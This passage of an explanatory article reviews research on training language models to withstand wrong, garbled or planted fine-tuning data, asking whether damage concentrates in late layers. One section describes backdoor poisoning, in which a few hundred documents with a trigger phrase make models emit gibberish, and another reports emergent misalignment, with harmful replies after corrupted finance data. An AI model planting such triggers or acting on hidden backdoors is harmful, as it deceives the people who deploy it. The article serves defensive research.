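# Training language models to withstand corrupted data by targeting their late layers: methods and evidence

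## What are contaminated training data, late layers and robustness?

Contaminated training data include examples that are wrong, garbled or planted. The corruption may be an accident, such as an annotator's mistake, or the work of an attacker. The contamination rate is the share of training examples that are corrupted. Researchers have proposed several ways to train language models so that bad examples do less harm. Some methods try to find the bad examples. Others restrain, reset or reshape the model's late layers, the processing steps nearest its output, because some evidence suggests that the damage is concentrated there.

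Much of this research concerns fine-tuning. A developer first pretrains a model on a very large body of general text, then fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller, specific dataset, such as customer-service dialogues or labeled restaurant reviews.

### One wrong answer in one training step

Suppose a fine-tuning set pairs the question "What is the capital of Australia?" with the answer "Sydney". The right answer is Canberra, and a competent pretrained model already gives Canberra a high probability.

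Training on the entry begins with a forward pass. The model splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines a token's vector with information from other tokens, transforms the result and outputs a new vector, called the token's hidden state or representation at that layer. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, Qwen2-0.5B has 24 and Llama-2-7B has 32. Which layers count as late depends on the model's depth, and there is no fixed rule for where they begin.

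After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose each city's name is one token, and the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.90, Sydney 0.05 and all other tokens combined 0.05. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the recorded answer. The recorded answer here is "Sydney", so the loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. If it were "Canberra", the loss would be about 0.1.

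Training then computes the gradient, which is the direction each number in the model would move to raise the loss. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) writes the gradient at the output as a prediction error, the model's distribution minus the target distribution. The target puts probability 1 on Sydney, so the error is 0.05 − 1 = −0.95 for Sydney and +0.90 for Canberra. Training moves against the gradient, so Sydney's score goes up and Canberra's goes down. A correct entry would have produced an error of only −0.10 on Canberra, so the wrong entry pushes more than nine times as hard because the model was right beforehand. Some methods therefore treat a high loss as a sign that an entry may be wrong, although a correct answer to a hard question also produces a high loss.

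The training program then uses the chain rule to work backward from the output through every layer, computing the gradient of the error with respect to each weight. It multiplies each gradient by a small number, the learning rate η, and subtracts the result from the weight. In ordinary fine-tuning, this changes the weights in both early and late layers.

The same weights also serve other questions. To a first approximation, one step on the training prompt u changes the logits z at another prompt o by

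Δz(o) ≈ −η · K(o, u) · [prediction error at u]

where K measures how far the gradients of the two prompts overlap. A lesson about Sydney should spill over into questions about the seat of the Australian parliament and hardly touch questions about cooking. One step does little. The harm builds up when many wrong entries push in the same direction, or when the model passes over the same entry until it has memorised it, that is, fitted an answer that the general pattern in the data does not predict.

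Many developers do not adjust every weight. One alternative, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. The layer then computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The developer chooses which layers receive a correction, so LoRA makes it easy to confine changes to one part of the model.

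The evidence is mixed on whether LoRA alone protects a model from corrupted data. In one experiment, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify reviews as positive or negative, using data with 40% of the labels flipped. Accuracy was 75.5% with full fine-tuning and 73.9% with LoRA, compared with 91.3% for full fine-tuning on clean labels. The paper also cites earlier work by Kim and colleagues that found LoRA and related methods generally more robust than full fine-tuning.

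### Two meanings of contamination

Many papers use "contamination" in a different sense, to mean that test questions have leaked into the training data. Leaked questions usually come with correct answers, and they distort the measurement by raising the model's score without a matching gain in ability. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, fine-tuned a Mistral model on data that included some questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark three times each. It scored 0.976 on the leaked questions, compared with 0.287 for a model without the leak. Some of this work also examines models layer by layer. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, detect leaked questions by removing key information from a question and measuring how the hidden states at each layer change. *A Narrowing Geometry in Contaminated Reasoning* describes contaminated models whose representations concentrate in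 fewer dimensions. These findings are about memorised correct answers, and they may not apply to wrong ones.

### Kinds of corruption

The Sydney entry is an example of label noise, where the input is intact but the target is wrong. Experimenters create label noise by flipping "positive" to "negative", or by replacing an answer with one from elsewhere in the dataset. It also occurs by accident. In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025), a language-model judge found a clear factual error in 11 of 40 machine-written training answers, though this is only a rough rate because the sample was small and there was a single judge. Human annotators also make mistakes. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) cites an average error rate of 3.3% across ten common datasets, and 23.7% in one dataset whose annotators were given unsuitable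 guidelines.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and receives a reward, which serves as the label. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks whose hidden tests decide the reward. Of the 2,001 tasks whose tests they judged, 55% had a test that rejected correct solutions. One such test relied on a private function that the task description never mentioned.

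Garbled text is text whose form is damaged, in either the input or the output. The noise experiments with GPT-2 and its successors added errors to the input, including typing errors in about 10% of words and grammatical slips such as "a apple". Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination*, reversed the order of the words or characters in the training answers. They reversed words to imitate faults in storing and processing data, and characters as a proxy for text in an unfamiliar transliteration. The two kinds of damage affect training differently because a garbled answer becomes a false target in the prediction error, while a typing error in the question changes the hidden states but leaves the target correct.

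An answer can also be fluent English but wrong for its question. In one entry from the same study, the instruction is to write the customer's next line in a service dialogue, and the clean answer is a question about a recent order. The mismatched version, taken at random from another entry, is "Deep, resonant, and vibrant." The counterfactual version, which another model wrote to contradict the instruction, is "No thanks, goodbye. I don't need any help." Mismatched answers can arise when a data pipeline merges its sources badly, and counterfactual ones can come from faulty synthetic data or sabotage. Counterfactual answers are harder to catch because they have the right format and stay on topic.

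An attacker can plant a trigger by adding poisoned examples in which a particular phrase precedes an unwanted behaviour. The finished model then has a backdoor, meaning that it behaves normally until the phrase appears. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish when the phrase appeared, but 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. The contamination rate is therefore a poor guide to this danger, and the number of poisoned examples is a better one. This is probably because clean documents do not contain the trigger, so they supply little or no gradient to counteract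 the poisoned ones.

### Robustness and how to measure it

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine-learning systems by the stage at which they occur. Poisoning attacks happen during training, and evasion attacks happen after deployment, when someone gives the model an input designed to mislead it. Backdoor attacks involve both stages, because the attacker plants the backdoor during training and triggers it later with an input. Accidental corruption can also affect either the training data or the inputs. Experimenters measure robustness to bad training data by training on corrupted examples and testing on clean ones, and robustness to bad inputs by corrupting the test examples. A model may do well on one measure and badly on the other, and "robust" in a paper's title can refer to either.

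For robustness to bad training data, a convenient measure is the recovery fraction, the share of the lost performance that a method wins back:

R = (method − contaminated) / (clean − contaminated)

All three scores come from the same test. "Clean" is the score after ordinary training on clean data, "contaminated" is the score after ordinary training on corrupted data, and "method" is the score after protected training on the same corrupted data. For example, if the clean score is 94, the contaminated score is 58, and a protective method brings the score to 80, then R = (80 − 58) / (94 − 58) = 22/36, or about 0.61. The clean and contaminated scores in this example are close to those in the review-classification experiments, where Qwen2-0.5B fell from 94.4% to 57.7% when 40% of the labels were flipped.

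The clean-data cost, which R does not measure, is the performance a protective method gives up when the training data contain no corruption. If the same method scores 92 on clean data and ordinary training scores 94, its clean-data cost is 2 points.

Qwen2-0.5B offers an instructive comparison, because it scored 70% on this task before any fine-tuning at all.

| Procedure | Score, clean data | Score, 40% of labels flipped | R | Clean-data cost |
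|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Hypothetical protective method | 92 | 80 | 0.61 | 2 |
| No fine-tuning | 70 | 70 | 0.33 | 24 |

Leaving the model unchanged "recovers" a third of the damage, so a method with an R of 0.3 would have been worse than doing nothing, which a reader could not tell from R alone. The drop in score on clean data reveals the problem, because a model that learns nothing from any example loses 24 points there. Whether a method is worth such a drop depends on how often the data are bad. If contamination this severe affects a fraction q of a developer's datasets and the rest are clean, the hypothetical method gains 22q points on average and loses 2(1 − q), so it is a net benefit once q exceeds one in twelve.

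Research on training strong models with labels from weaker ones uses the same kind of fraction, called "performance gap recovered", with the weak model's score in place of the contaminated score. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) reports values as low as −15.6%, for a student model that scored below its weak teacher. R can also fall below zero, when a method leaves the model worse than the corruption alone did.

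The recovery fraction R also becomes meaningless when the corruption did little harm. With typing errors in 20% of its training examples, Qwen2-0.5B scored 94.2, against 94.4 on clean data. Because the gap is only 0.2 points, a method that scored 94.0 would have an R of about −1, and the difference could be due to chance. Llama-2-7B even scored a point higher with 30% of its labels flipped than with none. R is informative only when the gap between clean and corrupted scores is large compared with the variation between training runs.

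### Acting on the examples or on the layers

A training step offers two places to intervene. For the weights θ in layer ℓ, a step on a batch of examples i makes the change

Δθ(ℓ) = −η(ℓ) · Σ w(i) · gradient of the loss on example i

Ordinary training sets every example weight w(i) to 1 and uses the same learning rate η in every layer.

One family of methods acts on the examples by lowering w(i) for suspect entries, setting it to zero to remove them, or correcting their targets. *AutoDataBench* (2026), a test of how well language models can do data research, gives the model under test examples of software function calls that the benchmark's designers have corrupted in seven ways. The model is not told what is wrong and must filter, repair or replace the examples before a smaller model trains on the result.

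Bad examples are hard to tell from difficult ones. In the SWE-Gym audit, 74% of the tasks that the base model never solved had a faulty test, but dropping the unsolved tasks brought no gain on average. The training method compares several attempts at one task and learns only if their rewards differ, so tasks that always fail almost never produce a gradient, whether or not they are faulty. The damage came from faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved, and dropping the unsolved tasks did not remove those. Training on audited tasks instead of the original set raised scores on two benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 points.

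The other family of methods acts on the layers. These methods lower η(ℓ) in the late layers or set it to zero, penalise weights or hidden states for moving away from their original values, or reset or reshape late layers after training. They don't require knowing which examples are bad, which makes them attractive when nobody can audit the data. But restraining a layer also limits what it can learn from good examples, and targeting late layers makes sense only if the damage is concentrated there. A method can also combine the two approaches, for instance by using hidden states to decide which examples to distrust.

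Scaria and colleagues call for "contamination-aware training protocols", and either family of methods could provide them. The most direct test of the late-layer idea would be to train a modern language model on contaminated data with a protocol aimed only at its late layers, then repeat the run with the same protocol aimed at other layers. No published study appears to have done this, so the case for late layers depends on experiments that test parts of the idea separately.

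## How much damage does contaminated fine-tuning data do?

Much of the evidence comes from Scaria and colleagues, who in November 2025 fine-tuned 23 language models on deliberately corrupted answers. The models came from six families and had between 270 million and 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Eleven were base models, which had only been pretrained, and twelve were instruction-tuned models, which their developers had also trained to answer requests.

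The clean training set held 11,265 instructions with answers, drawn from two public collections. The researchers corrupted only the answers, either by reversing their characters or words, or by replacing them with mismatched answers (which they call irrelevant) or counterfactual ones. To make the counterfactual answers, they told Gemini 2.5 Flash to keep the requested format but contradict the content. For example, when asked for the three largest countries, it would list Vatican City, Monaco and San Marino. A second Gemini model scored these answers from 0 to 5, and the researchers regenerated any that scored below 4.

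Corrupted answers made up 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training data. All 23 models were trained on both kinds of reversal, but only the instruction-tuned ones were also trained on irrelevant and counterfactual answers. This made 280 training runs. Each trained model then answered 2,018 test questions on subjects such as science, geography and history. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether each answer was correct and whether it followed the corrupted pattern. Human raters agreed with its judgments of correctness at least 95% of the time.

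### Results for the four corruptions

Before fine-tuning, the twelve instruction-tuned models averaged 81% on the test. Mean accuracy fell almost to zero when 25% of the training answers were reversed character by character, and to about 45% when the same share was reversed word by word. In both cases nearly all the output followed the reversed pattern, even though three-quarters of the training answers were normal.

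Irrelevant answers did much less harm. Accuracy fell gradually as their share grew, and the models mostly stayed on topic even at 75% contamination. At 100%, accuracy fell to about zero and the answers had almost no connection with the questions. Counterfactual answers did an intermediate amount of harm. Many models began giving them at 25% contamination, but on average they never made up more than about 70% of a model's answers, and accuracy stayed at about 25% at high contamination.

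A likely reason for the difference is that a model can learn a consistent pattern from reversed answers but not from irrelevant ones. A random answer to one question doesn't help the model predict the answer to the next, so relevant answers remain the clearest pattern in the data until none are left.

The first token may also help explain how reversing a quarter of the training answers could lead a model to reverse nearly all its output, though Scaria and colleagues did not test this. Nearly every reversed answer begins with a punctuation mark, usually a full stop, so at 25% contamination a model should learn to open with a full stop with a probability of roughly 0.25. Normal answers open with many different words, each of which may have a lower probability than that. A program that always picks the most probable token would then start with the full stop and continue in reverse.

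### What the accuracy scores measure

The near-zero accuracy of the models trained on reversed text does not show that they had forgotten everything, because it depends on how their answers were scored. Scaria and colleagues reversed each model's output before judging it, so that a correct answer written backwards would count as correct. The judge received the question, the reference answer and the reversed output, with instructions that did not mention reversal. If a model had resisted the corruption and written "Canberra", the judge would have received "arrebnaC" and might well have marked it wrong.

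This probably did not happen often, because most outputs were reversed. For word reversal, the ROUGE-2 scores support this. ROUGE-2 measures how many adjacent word pairs two texts share. After their word order was flipped back, Phi-4 Mini's answers scored 14.9 against the reference at 25% contamination and 16.8 at 100%. Normal answers flipped in the same way would have shared almost no word pairs with the reference.

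At 25% character reversal, the two exceptions to the collapse were the Llama 3.2 3B base model, which scored 47.0%, and the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 1B, which scored 25.2%. Most models scored below 5%. Of all 23 models, these two also had the lowest BLEU scores, which measure overlap with the reference answers. If they had been writing correct answers backwards, reversing the text for scoring would have produced ordinary English and a high BLEU score. They were probably still answering many questions normally, and the judge sometimes managed to read those answers in reverse. If so, 47.0% may understate how well the Llama model resisted the contamination. At 50% contamination, its BLEU score rose while its accuracy collapsed, as one would expect if it had by then switched to writing backwards.

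For the other models, a score near zero mostly shows that they had adopted a format that they could not produce correctly. An earlier study by the same group, *Can Small Language Models Learn, Unlearn, and Retain Noise Patterns?* (Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani, 2024), fine-tuned four small models on clean data, after which they scored between 72.2% and 95.7% on ordinary questions. When the prompt gave five examples of answers with reversed characters and asked for another, the same models scored between 0 and 1.2%. With reversed words they scored between 31% and 75%, a range that includes the 45% in the later study. A model can therefore get such scores without having lost any knowledge.

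Retraining on clean data also reversed most of the damage in the 2024 experiments. Fine-tuning the clean-trained models on reversed characters cut their accuracy to 6.4% or less. After further training on the original clean set, accuracy returned to between 65.2% and 90.7%, a recovery fraction of 0.89 to 0.97. A method that protects against this kind of corruption therefore has to be compared with simply retraining the model, at least where a developer has clean data.

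### The missing clean control

Measuring the harm from contamination requires a comparison with the same model fine-tuned on clean data. Scaria and colleagues instead compared their contaminated models with off-the-shelf instruction-tuned models with no further training, and they had no separate baselines for the base models. The drop in accuracy therefore combines the effect of the bad answers with the effect of fine-tuning itself.

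Fine-tuning can lower scores even when the data is uncorrupted. *How2Everything* (2026) fine-tuned models to write step-by-step instructions for everyday tasks. The instruction-tuned OLMo-3-7B fell from 30.2 to 22.1 on the paper's test, while the three base models changed by little more than a point. Developers have already refined how instruction-tuned models answer, and training these models to imitate new answers can undo some of that work.

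The choice of baseline can even reverse a conclusion. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averaged 56.7% on four mathematics benchmarks before fine-tuning. It averaged 66.3% after training on 4,618 long worked solutions with correct answers, and 63.1% after training on the same number of solutions that all ended in wrong answers. The wrong solutions appear to add 6.4 points if the baseline is the model before fine-tuning, but the score is 3.2 points lower than that of the model trained on correct solutions.

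Ordinary fine-tuning could not plausibly explain a fall from about 80% to nearly zero, so this objection does not undermine the main result on character reversal. The clean-trained models in the 2024 study also scored well, which suggests that the training set itself does not do much harm. But smaller differences, such as a drop of a few points with 25% irrelevant answers, could come from either the contamination or ordinary fine-tuning.

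### Wrong answers in larger models

Developers are more likely to meet fluent but wrong answers than reversed text, and larger models seem to tolerate many such answers. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in four fields, with between 10% and 90% of the answers wrong. A language-model judge then graded the fine-tuned models' answers to 100 test questions in each field. The table gives the percentage of answers the judge graded poor or dangerous when the incorrect training answers were obviously wrong.

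| Share of training answers that were wrong | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

With up to 25% incorrect data, the results are hard to distinguish from those of the untouched model. Serious damage begins between 50% and 75%. According to the paper's abstract, 10 to 25% incorrect data "dramatically" degrades performance, but these figures do not support that claim. However, the figures lack a clean control, because Ouyang and colleagues also used the untouched model as their point for fully correct data.

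At the highest contamination rates, the harm spread beyond the subject of the training data, a phenomenon known as emergent misalignment. When 90% of the finance answers in its fine-tuning data were obviously wrong, GPT-4o gave harmful replies to 22.5% of questions not directly about finance. With subtly wrong answers, the figure was 38.9%. At 50% contamination, both figures were zero.

Mathematical reasoning shows a similar tolerance, with limits that depend on the type of corruption. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct still scored 62.0% after training on worked solutions with 70% of their digits replaced by random ones, but only 2.7% when all the digits were replaced. Shuffling all the reasoning steps removed the whole benefit of training, leaving the model at 56.1%. Replacing the steps with ones from correct solutions to other problems left it at 44.5%, well below its score before training. As with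 the small models, damage to the structure of an answer lowered scores more than errors in its content.

Models do not necessarily memorise the wrong answers they are trained on. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on faulty reasoning and then tested it on the same questions. Its accuracy rose by 21.5 points, compared with 23.3 for a version trained on correct reasoning. If it had memorised the faulty solutions, its score should have fallen.

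Errors that follow a rule are more dangerous. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to make the same systematic mistakes in mathematics as a student with a particular misunderstanding. Base models needed 2,000 correct examples of each problem type to reach 90% accuracy, but they learned many of the misconceptions from far fewer. As Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned a misconception, it also got worse at problems the misconception did not apply to. Mixing correct examples into the training data removed this decline.

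These results fit the contrast between reversed and irrelevant answers. A contamination rate is a poor guide to the likely damage without some idea of whether the errors share a pattern. Planted triggers are the extreme case, since a few hundred consistent examples can be enough to cause damage.

### Are larger models more vulnerable?

Scaria and colleagues found that larger models learned to give counterfactual answers more readily, most clearly in the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families. They call this the "capability curse", meaning that models that follow instructions better also follow bad examples more readily. They add that the strongest models, such as Phi-4 Mini, lost the most accuracy.

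The loss of accuracy is a weak measure of how well a model learned the bad examples, because a model that starts with higher accuracy can lose more. Phi-4 Mini started at 96.6% and the smallest Gemma model at 42.1%. If both fell to 25%, Phi-4 Mini would lose 72 points and the Gemma model 17, even if they had learned the bad examples equally well. How often each model followed the counterfactual pattern is a better measure, and it rose with model size.

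With word reversal, accuracy at 25% contamination rose from 19.6% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 51.2% in the largest. This isn't clear evidence of the opposite trend, because the larger models may have been just as contaminated but better at writing backwards, which raises the score.

The group's own earlier work contains a clear counterexample to the idea that size alone makes a model vulnerable. In 2024, Scaria and colleagues trained four models on false answers to general-knowledge questions. Three scored 34% to 36%, compared with 67% to 91% after training on true answers. Phi-2, the largest of the four, scored 92.6%, less than two points below its score after training on true answers. The researchers suggest that its carefully selected, textbook-like pretraining data protected it, but they had no way to test this directly.

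Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of size over a wider range in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on data in which at most 2% of the examples were harmful or biased. Larger models generally learned the bad behaviour faster, but in the Gemma 2 family they probably learned it more slowly. The scores also reflect how specific and convincing a harmful answer is, so a larger model may score higher partly because it writes better answers of every kind. Together, the studies make the capability curse plausible as a general tendency, with exceptions that seem to depend on how a model was built.

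Bowen and colleagues used a form of LoRA, so the tendency also occurs without full fine-tuning. Scaria and colleagues did not test LoRA, a gap they acknowledge. They call for "contamination-aware training protocols" but do not test any. They measured only the models' outputs and did not examine layers, so their 280 runs don't show whether protecting the late layers helps.

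## Does the damage sit in the late layers?

Researchers usually find the largest differences in the late layers when they compare a model fine-tuned on corrupted data with the same model fine-tuned on clean data. But a small change early in the model can grow as later layers process it, so these differences don't show that the late layers store the damage. A better test is to replace some of the layers and see whether the damage goes away. In most such experiments, the wrong answers a model had memorised depended on many layers, and the early or middle ones often mattered most. Two studies found more evidence that the damage sits in the late layers.

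### Noise experiments on three models

The claim that damage concentrates in the late layers is based largely on *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on three tasks: judging whether a review is positive or negative, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. They corrupted 20, 30 or 40% of the training examples with typos, grammatical errors or wrong targets (flipped review labels, mismatched answers or mismatched translations). They then tested every model on the same 1,000 clean examples.

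The table gives the scores with wrong targets, measured as accuracy for reviews, F1 (word overlap with the right answer) for questions and BLEU for translation.

| Task | Model | Clean | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Reviews | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Reviews | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
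| Questions | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Questions | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Translation | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Translation | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| Translation | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

Typing errors and grammatical slips did little harm. Even at 40%, they never lowered a score by more than about two points, and several scores rose.

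Llama-2's scores do not fall steadily as corruption increases. On questions, it scored 52.2 when 30% of the training answers were wrong but 73.9 when 40% were. More corruption should not repair a model, so the likely explanation is variation between training runs. To check this, the researchers repeated the 40% review run with three other random seeds, which changed details such as the order of the training data. Accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%, the last far below the 50% expected from guessing. The models trained on clean data all scored between 94% and 95%. A protective method that scored 95% in a single run on the corrupted data might therefore have had no effect.

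The comparison of full fine-tuning with LoRA on GPT-2 needs the same caution, because the 1.6-point gap is too small to rank them. The researchers made this comparison because they had fully fine-tuned GPT-2 but had trained the two larger models with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights to save memory. The similar scores suggest that the training method does not explain why some models were damaged more than others, but they do not show that LoRA and full fine-tuning change the same layers.

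The choice of which labels to flip made a larger difference. GPT-2 scored 75.5% when the researchers flipped the labels of examples selected for their influence on the model, but 82.3% when they picked the examples at random. Accidental errors may therefore do less harm than the score in the table suggests.

### Measuring change layer by layer

To see where the noise had changed the models, the researchers gave the same test examples to a clean model and a noisy one and compared their hidden states at each layer. Their main measure was linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Let H be a table of the clean model's hidden states at one layer, with a row for each example and a column for each number in the vector, after subtracting the mean of each column. Let H̃ be the same table for the noisy model. Then

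CKA = ‖H̃ᵀH‖² / (‖HᵀH‖ · ‖H̃ᵀH̃‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that both models arrange the examples in the same way relative to one another, apart from rotation, reflection and overall scale.

Suppose there are four reviews and each hidden state is a single number. The clean model gives (1, 1, −1, −1), with the two positive reviews on one side and the two negative ones on the other. The noisy model gives (1, 1, 1, −3). Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding gives 1 + 1 − 1 + 3 = 4, whose square is 16. The sums of squares are 4 and 12, so CKA is 16/(4 × 12), or 1/3. The score is low because the noisy model puts the third review on the wrong side and the fourth further out.

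If the noisy model instead gave (−1, −1, 1, 1), CKA would be (−4)²/(4 × 4) = 1. Every number has changed sign, but the same reviews are still grouped together. If this were the final layer and the output step had not changed, the model would get every review wrong. Two models can therefore have a high CKA and still behave differently.

The researchers also looked for the layers where the correct answer becomes readable. For reviews, they used probing, which trains a simple classifier to predict the label from one layer's hidden states. For the other tasks, they used the logit lens, which feeds an intermediate hidden state straight into the model's output step to show which tokens the model would rank highest if it stopped at that layer. The correct answer was generally easier to read in later layers, except in the review task, where the pattern was less regular.

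The clean and noisy models also usually differed most in those later layers. Their similarity, measured by CKA, was high in the early layers and lower in the late ones, and wrong targets reduced it more than typing or grammatical errors did. The exception was Qwen2 on translation, where the early layers were not more similar than the late ones. The differences were too large to be ordinary variation between clean runs. Clean models trained with different seeds had a CKA of at least 0.89, compared with 0.11 to 0.42 for the noisy models in the same check.

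The researchers then separated the test reviews whose predicted label had changed from the rest. For Qwen2 with 40% of labels flipped, CKA at the final layer was 0.26 for the changed reviews and 0.61 for the others. This contrast is less informative than it looks, because a model computes its answer from the final hidden state. A review with a new answer will almost always have a new final hidden state, wherever in the model the change began.

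Attention, which controls how much each token draws on the others, changed only slightly. The changes were largest in the early layers of GPT-2 and Qwen2 and the early to middle layers of Llama-2, rather than the late ones.

### How an early change can show up late

Suppose a model has four layers and represents each review by one number, positive for a good review and negative for a bad one. Training on corrupted data changes only the first layer, and only by moving its output for a borderline negative review from −0.1 to 0.1. In both the clean and noisy models, each of the other three layers triples its input and limits the result to between −1 and 1.

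| After layer | Clean model | Noisy model | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, −0.1, −1 | 1, 1, 0.1, −1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1, 1, −0.3, −1 | 1, 1, 0.3, −1 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 1, 1, −0.9, −1 | 1, 1, 0.9, −1 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, 1, −1 | 0.33 |

Only restoring layer 1 repairs the model, although the damage appears to be in layers 3 and 4 when measured by CKA. Those two layers are already the same as the clean model's, so replacing them would change nothing, and freezing them during training would not have helped either.

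Something similar can happen in real models. In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on correct answers to biomedical questions and divided the model into 408 components. Asiaee then copied the activations (outputs) of selected components from the fine-tuned model into the original to see how much of the improvement they carried over. Five components chosen for their individual effects carried over 94% of it. Copying the five whose activations had changed most made the original model worse, by an amount equal to 71% of the improvement.

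This was a single training run, and more than half of the improvement came from learning to stop after the answer. In the smaller Pythia-410M, ranking components by how much they had changed worked almost as well on the same task as ranking them by their effect. On mathematics problems, ranking by size of change did worse than choosing at random. The size of a change can therefore point to the cause, but not reliably.

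Probes have a similar weakness. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) looked for signals linked to failures in language-model agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. In all five model families tested, a probe could read the signal at a much earlier layer than the one where altering it changed the agent's behaviour. In a Qwen model, altering the signal at layer 24 reversed the behaviour in 23% of cases, while altering it at layer 12 or 20 had no effect.

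### Replacing layers in image models

The idea that networks memorise in their last layers comes mainly from image classification. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested it by changing 10% of the labels in three image datasets to a random wrong class, then training networks until they had memorised nearly all the wrong labels.

They first measured how much the mislabelled and correctly labelled images each contributed to the gradient. The mislabelled images made up a tenth of the data but contributed about as much as all the others combined. This was true throughout the network, with no layer standing out. For most of the time the network was memorising the wrong labels, the gradients of the two groups pointed in nearly opposite directions.

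Their main causal test, layer retraining, has four steps:

1. Take a network that has memorised the wrong labels.
2. Reset one layer to its weights from before training, and freeze all the others.
3. Train the reset layer on the correctly labelled images only.
4. Show the network the mislabelled images and count how often it still gives the wrong labels.

The retrained layer has never been exposed to the wrong labels, so if the network still produces them, the other layers must contain enough information to do so. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave nearly all the wrong labels after retraining. Rewinding single layers to an earlier stage of training also did not show that the last layers were critical.

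Retraining a layer can rule it out as the place where the wrong labels are stored, but cannot confirm that it stored them. If the wrong labels disappear, the layer may have stored them, or the retraining may have found another solution that fits the clean images. When one layer was retrained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the network still gave more than 70% of the wrong labels partway through, but fewer than 10% by the end.

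Maini and colleagues then looked at units smaller than layers. They switched off the most important neurons for a given image one at a time until the network's answer changed. In convolutional layers, they switched off whole channels, which are groups of neurons that detect the same feature. The answer changed after about 5 removals on average for mislabelled images and about 16 for clean images. The important neurons were scattered over several layers in much the same way for both groups. This suggests that a few neurons spread over several layers can hold a memorised label.

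### Sending memorisation to chosen neurons

That result led the team to a training method called example-tied dropout. In every layer, it keeps one set of neurons active for all images. It also assigns each image a few of the remaining neurons, which are active only when that image comes up in training. The shared neurons are trained on every image, so they tend to learn general patterns. A label that fits no pattern can easily be stored in the image's own neurons. After training, the method switches off all the image-specific neurons.

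The table shows results when 10% of the training labels were wrong. CIFAR-10 contains photographs of objects and animals, and SVHN contains house numbers. Each entry gives the percentage before and after switching off the image-specific neurons.

| Dataset | Wrong training labels reproduced | Correct training labels reproduced | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3 → 3.1 | 99.9 → 90.8 | 79.3 → 82.7 |
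| MNIST | 100 → 0.1 | 100 → 99.2 | 99.0 → 99.3 |
| SVHN | 99.6 → 1.4 | 99.9 → 95.8 | 89.5 → 89.6 |

The method can be used without knowing which labels are wrong. It also removes the memory of some good examples, mostly unusual or ambiguous images, and of some images that were mislabelled in the original collection. Increasing the proportion of shared neurons reduced this loss but let them memorise more wrong labels. In one set of CIFAR-10 runs, raising it from 10% to 60% increased the proportion of correct labels reproduced from 86.9% to 95.0%, and of wrong labels from 2.8% to 6.9%. These runs do not show how much the method harms performance when the training data is clean, because the researchers trained all the networks on data with wrong labels.

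*Memorization Sinks* (2025) applied the idea to language models trained on simple stories, some of which appeared many times. With the memorisation neurons switched off, the model predicted new stories about as well as a normally trained one. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from near zero to about two-thirds of the loss of a model that had not memorised them, so the method removed much of the memorisation but not all of it. These stories were memorised word for word, and wrong answers may behave differently.

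### Replacing layers in language models

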